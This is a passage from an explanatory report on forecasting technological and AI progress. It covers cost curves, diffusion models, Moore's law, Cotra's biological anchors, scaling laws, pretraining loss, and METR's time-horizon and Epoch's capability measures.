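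Among technologies that improved, those that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, though they suggest that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. If the pattern holds for AI, predictions should have wide ranges when progress is rapid.

These ranges are still too narrow, because the simple formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another, and actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this *autocorrelation*. It widens the ten-year range for solar modules to between 18 and 76 percent of today's cost, and raises the chance that they become no cheaper from about 4 percent to more than 8 percent. With the correction, their forecast from 2013 gave a 5 percent chance that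 modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### How well the model did

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data for each (m = 5) so that even short records would yield many tests. Errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected formula predicted. The forecasts overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 6,391 independent tests would. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same forecasts on artificial data sets generated from their model and checked whether the resulting errors were similar to the real ones.

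Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the comparison's maximum of 16 yearly changes. This is evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, because older data would make forecasts worse if the rates changed much. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this. The correction for autocorrelation is less secure than the rest of the model, because Farmer and Lafond assumed stronger autocorrelation than estimates from individual technologies suggested, choosing the value that matched the errors they were trying to explain.

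The choice of technologies also makes the model look more accurate. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, so someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have known that it would be dropped. The test therefore measures how well forecasters can predict the pace of progress in technologies that did improve, but it provides much less evidence about whether a new technology will improve at all.

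The sample also reflects which data were available. Farmer and Lafond class about three-quarters of the 53 technologies as chemicals and only four as hardware. They repeated the test many times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in the same way, so the result does not depend on a few unusual cases. But this check can't correct for the absence of technologies that failed before anyone recorded their costs.

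The model also does not predict *structural breaks*, where a trend changes speed or direction. For example, the cost of building coal power plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond left breaks in their data, so the errors they measured include the effects of breaks. They conclude that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring about a large group of technologies, but it does not help predict a break in any one of them. Breaks can also speed progress up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, finds that since about 2010 each doubling of experience has brought a larger fall in cost than before. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing at its rate since 2010.

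All these results concern the cost of a unit, and they are most reliable when the unit stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is as useful as it ever was, but a modern television does far more than an old one, so the falling price of a television reflects only part of the improvement. This problem is severe for AI. The price of generating a page of text is easy to record, but a page from a better model may be worth much more. Cost curves also describe products that already exist. They can help forecast how cheap a given AI capability will become, but forecasting when a new capability will first appear also requires a link between cost and performance.

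### Experts against models

Meng, Way and colleagues compared cost models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took six energy technologies for which experts had earlier given probability ranges for future costs, produced hindcasts for them with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

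The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. CMCC, a climate research institute that took part, says in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases.

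Six technologies are a small sample, and the forecast errors are probably related because policy and market changes lowered costs across the whole energy sector. The longest forecasts covered ten years. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

Other evidence suggests that experts can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite US forecasts that underestimated nuclear power costs by a factor of about three for several decades. By contrast, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

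Experts may be more useful when they describe a technology than when they predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar and wind power, the predicted cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method combines expert judgement with a reference class and suits new technologies, which have too short a record for a cost curve.

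The comparison between experts and models has limited relevance to the AGI surveys. Models can produce energy forecasts that rival those of experts because there are years of cost data to extrapolate, but no comparable series measures progress towards AGI in a fixed unit. The comparison is more relevant to short-term questions about AI prices or test scores, where forecasters can check experts' answers against a simple trend.

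### From cost to adoption

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and sets out a research agenda. Some of the newer work is on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology among its users. Adoption usually follows a sigmoid curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, published in August, examine 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. In their preferred model, the growth rate falls as adoption approaches the ceiling:

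growth rate = k[1 − (Y/L)^β]

Y is the current level of adoption, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The familiar symmetrical curve has β = 1. The researchers found that β = 2/3 worked better for the whole group, which means the number of new users peaks slightly before adoption reaches half its ceiling. After they adjusted for each technology's speed, size and starting date, a single curve explained 93 percent of the variation.

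Fitting a curve to a completed history is much easier than forecasting from an early stage, so the researchers also ran hindcasts. When a hindcast started with a technology at only 5 percent of its ceiling, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even decades ahead. The probability ranges were somewhat too narrow, so they widened them to match the hindcast errors.

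The sample again over-represents successful technologies. From 1,362 series, the researchers kept only technologies that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling, because they needed to know the outcome. This excludes products that spread to 5 percent of a market and then disappeared. A forecaster also can't know when a technology has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, because the ceiling is not yet known.

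Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and Wagenvoort's thesis estimates that solar is anywhere between 0.3 and 14 percent of the way to its eventual level. The August paper therefore gives a wide 90 percent range for solar in 2050, 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85. (A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2024.) The thesis had a similar median, 80, but a wider range of 13 to 470. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, which provides some evidence about its ceiling, and the range for wind is only 4 to 17.

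A forecast of AI adoption made while use is still growing exponentially would face the same difficulty. Until growth begins to slow, the data contain little information about where adoption will level off, so the forecast depends heavily on what happened to earlier technologies.

Some of the same researchers now plan to apply their methods to AI. The Oxford Martin School has set up a Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, led by Doyne Farmer, which covers the energy transition and AI. It will collect data on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, and publish the results on the website Our World in Data. The diffusion model is fairly well suited to the adoption data, since researchers can count AI users as they counted mobile phone users. Capabilities are harder to measure because they have no agreed unit. The only recent publication that INET Oxford lists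 for the programme is the August diffusion paper, whose forecasts are for solar and wind power.

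## How much rests on Moore's law?

For decades, people forecast the arrival of human-level AI by estimating how much computing power it would need, then using Moore's law, the performance curve for computing, to find the year when that much would be affordable. Forecasters still use this method, but cheaper hardware now explains only part of the growth in computing power used for AI. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

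### What Moore claimed, and what still holds

In a 1965 magazine article, Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had doubled about every year. He expected this to continue for another decade, reaching 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Both forecasts were about components per chip, but AI forecasters mostly need to know how much computation a dollar buys.

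These measures used to improve together but no longer do. According to a 2013 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the speed of a single processor fell behind the old trend in 2004, while computations per dollar kept improving. Growth in transistor density has since slowed too. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, has 21 billion transistors. Its Blackwell chip from 2024 joins two pieces of silicon, each about the size of a V100, with 104 billion transistors apiece. That is a fivefold increase in density in seven years, or a doubling about every three years. Moore's 1975 rate would have given an elevenfold increase.

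Price-performance has kept up better. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, this ratio rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. It has only about 14 times as many transistors, so much of the gain came from using each transistor better, chiefly in circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic.

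Price-performance improved unevenly, rising only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Price-performance also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 in these data, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

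### Comparing computers with brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because he could compare it with robot vision. In 1998 he calculated that the retina makes about ten million detections of edges or motion a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s. In a 1988 book he had used a figure ten times lower and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010.

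The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020. When people pointed out that Moore's law must end, Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows a sigmoid curve and levels off, but argued that a better one then takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expected human and artificial intelligence to merge.

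By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought a peak of about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ simple (8-bit) operations a second. That is nearly twice what Moravec estimated was needed to match the human brain, but about a hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate. Moore's law doesn't show which estimate is right, and at the present rate of improvement a hundredfold increase would take more than eleven years.

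Hardware is also useless without the right software. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge based a 1993 forecast on hardware trends, and MIRI reports that he acknowledged this problem ten years later. MIRI's article also describes a case where extrapolation worked. In 1989, entrants in the world computer chess championship guessed when a program would beat the human champion, which happened in 1997. Only one of the 43 named the right year, and 11 said 2010 or later. Kurzweil extrapolated the performance of chess programs and was almost exactly right. He could do this because the programs had improved steadily for two decades on a scale that also rated human players, and no such scale exists for general intelligence.

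### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known descendant of these forecasts is a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model, where Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much it would take to run one. She also replaced the single comparison with six. Three of them use this formula:

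training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it does a human second's worth of thinking. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. KP^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs, according to a scaling law fitted to earlier networks. H is the *effective horizon*, the number of subjective seconds of work the model must do to learn from one example. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might wait months.

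If the horizon H is one second and the model needs 10¹⁵ examples, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations. With a horizon of 10⁷ seconds (about four months), it takes 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

| Anchor | What determines the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain while a person grows up | 5% |
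| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains in evolutionary history | 10% |
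| None of these | | 10% |

The requirements run from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount, using three trends:

- **The price of computation.** A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and the price would halve every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.
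- **Willingness to spend.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest national economy, then grow with that economy.

For any year, the probability is the share of the weighted requirements that developers can afford by then. It is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. This is the inside-view model mentioned earlier, which has a median of 2052.

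A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. Cotra's inputs support this objection for late dates. They allow the price of computation to fall 2.5-million-fold from its 2025 level before it reaches a limit. Spending can rise only about 400-fold before it reaches 1 percent of US GDP in the early 2040s, and then it grows by about 3 percent a year. A forecast for 2070 therefore depends mostly on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve, although investors' spending heavily affects a forecast for 2030.

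### Do brains tell engineers anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, rejected the method altogether in 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems differently, so the computation one used is a poor guide to how much the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an equally capable machine must too. He also expected that if existing AI methods weren't going to produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

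Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares this argument with the record so far. Alexander finds no new method that the framework couldn't account for, since AI improved mainly through larger training runs and efficiency gains that researchers could express as a multiple of computing power. The closest exception came in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. This record supports Cotra's choice to track computing power, but it is much weaker evidence for the anchors, because nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI requires. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result, and he can't tell whether that reflects good design or luck.

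Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model describes, and he points out that it omits obstacles such as a lack of suitable training data. Cotra's model ignores factors that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature. Karnofsky uses Cotra's model to set limits on reasonable opinion. By 2060, he argues, developers will be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could think necessary, and they will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He puts the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

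This reply works better against very late dates than against very early ones. Abundant computing power gives developers many ways to succeed, including wasteful ones, which is a reason to doubt that success will take centuries. But a more efficient method could succeed before developers have enough computing power for the wasteful ones. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of success by 2036 above 50 percent, because he separately judged that such a method was unlikely to appear within 15 years.

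### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's figures for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar and $1 billion of spending, imply that the largest training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is close for a forecast made five years ahead, though two errors may have cancelled out. Rose Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2022 Cotra had raised her estimate of operations per dollar almost tenfold and become more doubtful about a $1 billion run by 2025.

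Cotra's serious error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. Her rate works out at about 1.3-fold a year, but Alexander cites estimates of about threefold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the value of each operation by less than 4 and the second by 243. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test. Later work found that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

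A successor model by Tom Davidson put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Updating its growth rates for computing power and algorithms moved the date to 2034, and also assuming that AI could already automate a few percent of AI research moved it to about 2030.

Other forecasters predicted spending less accurately. Hadshar put the median forecasts of superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model, which moved its median date from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Spending accounted for more of the change in the date than hardware prices did. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that on a run by 2023.

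### Growth without better chips, or without more money

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. Multiplying these two increases gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and cheaper computation for about one-quarter.

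Holding one factor still shows how much depends on it:

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5× | 5 months | about 3,100× |
| Hardware stops improving | 3.5× | 7 months | about 525× |
| Spending stops rising | 1.49× | 21 months | about 7× |

Training compute would therefore keep growing quickly for a while if chips stopped improving, but its growth would fall to roughly the pace of Moore's law if spending stopped growing. In practice, spending and chip progress are linked, because if chips stopped improving, investors might give up on larger models or pay more to make up the difference. The growth rates also cover different periods, since the chip figure starts only in 2023.

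Algorithmic progress adds to this. If spending stayed flat but efficiency still tripled every year, effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year. That is probably an overestimate, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The growth can also be divided into chip speed, which Epoch AI estimates rose 1.41-fold a year for models released since 2018, the number of chips, which rose 1.69-fold, and the length of training runs, which rose 1.53-fold. By these estimates, more chips supplied about two-fifths of the growth and longer runs about a third. Chip speed differs from price-performance because a faster chip usually costs more. The first breakdown counts both additional chips and additional months of use as spending.

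Longer training runs can't keep adding as much to the growth in training compute. A run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms, and Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months. The length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the fivefold annual increase in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but that would cost more.

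Spending has limits as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This spending covers both training and running models, and is growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to roughly $640 billion a year, about 2 percent of US GDP. Spending growth will have to slow long before chip designers reach any physical limit, and forecasts would then depend more on hardware than they do today.

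### Prices can rise while technology improves

The price of computer memory fell for decades, with interruptions, but rose sharply in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The same factories make ordinary memory, so the shortage also made phones and computers more expensive.

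Memory technology is still improving. HBM4, the latest standard for high-bandwidth memory, doubles the number of data connections in each stack. Memory prices rose because demand grew faster than companies could build factories, and much of that demand came from the same AI spending that drives training compute. A forecaster who treats spending and hardware prices as independent will miss that a surge in spending can temporarily reverse the fall in prices.

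The forecast depends partly on how long the reversal lasts. In the random walk model described earlier, a price shock raises all later prices, but the effect of a shortage may fade as new factories open. Epoch AI's price-performance series can't yet show whether the reversal is lasting or temporary, because it ends in 2025 and assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale.

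## Which trends do AI forecasters extrapolate now?

Computing power is only an input to AI, so forecasters also extrapolate measures of performance to predict what models will be able to do. They now focus mostly on three: how well a model predicts text, how long a task it can complete, and how it scores on an index built from many tests. Machine learning researchers developed the first measure. The other two use statistics that psychologists developed for exams.

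### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. During this stage, called *pretraining*, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if p were always 1, it would be 0.

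A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a widely used version to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

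Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should then have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about a hundred times as much training compute and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves the part above E from 0.25 to 0.12. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again, so steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

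Developers can fit the equation to small, cheap models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss for this reason. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. The loss is an average over many tokens, most of them easy to predict, so it can barely change even when the model gets much better at the few that determine whether a proof or a program is correct. Small improvements also compound. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds in 90 percent. A smooth fall in the error rate can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

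### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI released them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It measured them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of their training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches some of the losses with abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.94 above, because loss depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

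Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more abilities to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

The loss has recently fallen much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

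A scaling law with steadily growing compute would have predicted a slight slowdown, so the break needs another explanation. OpenAI may have been catching up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once in early 2026. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only a smaller part to AI doing some of the work.

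If catching up explains most of the break, the newer rate is a poor guide to 2027, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. The steep line also covers only nine months. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss would miss whatever developers do after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, they let a model attempt problems and reward it for good results. This is how they produced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pretraining loss doesn't register the improvement. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the figures that Kaplan used to make this point:

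| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the models by loss would not put the highest scorer first.

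### Item response theory

Forecasters who want to track abilities directly have to start from test results, which are hard to compare over many years. A test that every model fails one year may be too easy for all models three years later, and models of different ages have often taken different tests. Examiners face the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability p of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

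ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. An advantage of one unit raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. Statisticians choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. A model from 2020 and one from 2026 can then be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as models in between took both.

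The units of this scale have no meaning outside the calculation. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. One remedy is to tie the scale to something familiar, as the Lexile Framework does for reading ability. METR did this for AI, using the time humans take to complete tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR published its time horizon measure in March 2025 and later enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

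1. METR writes software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of tasks it lacked usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead.
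3. Each AI model attempts the tasks on its own, usually several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which gives the probability of success for a task that takes a human t minutes.
5. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the same form as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − b log₂(t)

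If a is 3 and b is 0.5 for some model, the right-hand side is zero when log₂(t) is 6, so the model's 50 percent horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It would complete 73 percent of 16-minute tasks and 27 percent of tasks lasting just over four hours. Its 80 percent horizon would be about 9 minutes, so a quoted horizon means little without the success rate.

METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build the trend into the data. The line fits closely, with an R² of 0.98 in METR's original study. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the estimates:

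| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR ignores how long the AI takes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. A model with that horizon can do some 12-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the attempts had the same result in 83 percent of model-task pairs, compared with about 60 percent if attempts were independent.

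The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a program can mark them. In an ordinary job, as Lee points out, goals change and people disagree about whether the result is any good. METR's *Notes* describe a study of another programming test, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in the companies' real work than the benchmark suggests. He also reports that the horizon inside OpenAI, at an 80 percent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

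### Which doubling time?

METR's current figures, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports them, include a slow trend and a fast one. The difference looks modest until someone extends it by two years:

| Period fitted | Doubling time (95 percent interval) | Growth over two years | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 13-fold | 160 hours |
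| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 48-fold | 570 hours |

At 40 hours a week, that is the difference between a task that takes one month and one that takes more than three. The uncertainty in the faster estimate matters almost as much, since its interval runs from 23-fold to 113-fold growth. Using all the data gives a longer record but includes models from before the boom. The later period is more relevant if whatever sped up progress will continue, but misleading if the cause was a single improvement. Tadepalli uses the faster figure because it covers the years when developers have used AI in their own research.

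METR's series of time-horizon measurements ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, most likely because the tasks had become too easy. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and its longest tasks take a human about 30 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because several engineers would have to spend weeks writing and timing each one.

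### Equal multiples, unequal steps

People often treat the time horizon as a measure of general capability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a seven-month doubling time and conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The calculation is correct for task length, but it applies to capability only if a task that takes 5,000 times as long is 5,000 times as demanding, which nobody has shown.

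Nguyen and Fithian tested a weaker assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. METR's equation requires this because it uses a straight line in log₂(t). Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve and used the results from 26 models to determine its shape. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

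To check that the flexible curve did more than fit old data more closely, they estimated it on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. It beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, some based on the Brier score. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the latest estimates.

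They also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a sound record of steadily rising ability on software tasks, with a time scale that is unreliable in places. The unreliable scale matters more for forecasting than for describing the past, because predicting a 300-hour horizon requires assuming that the link between time and difficulty is the same beyond 30 hours as below, and that link has already failed once in the middle of the range. The link can also be much weaker outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos.

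### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses item response theory but leaves out human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, and reports each model's ability as a single number. Anthropic's index in the table of losses above is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Because the ECI doesn't require timing human workers, it can combine results from many subjects, and Epoch AI can add harder tests as models improve. But the number is harder to interpret. A forecast that the best model will gain 15 points by next year can be scored precisely, but an employer can't tell from it which jobs the model will be able to do.

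Forecasters use the index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

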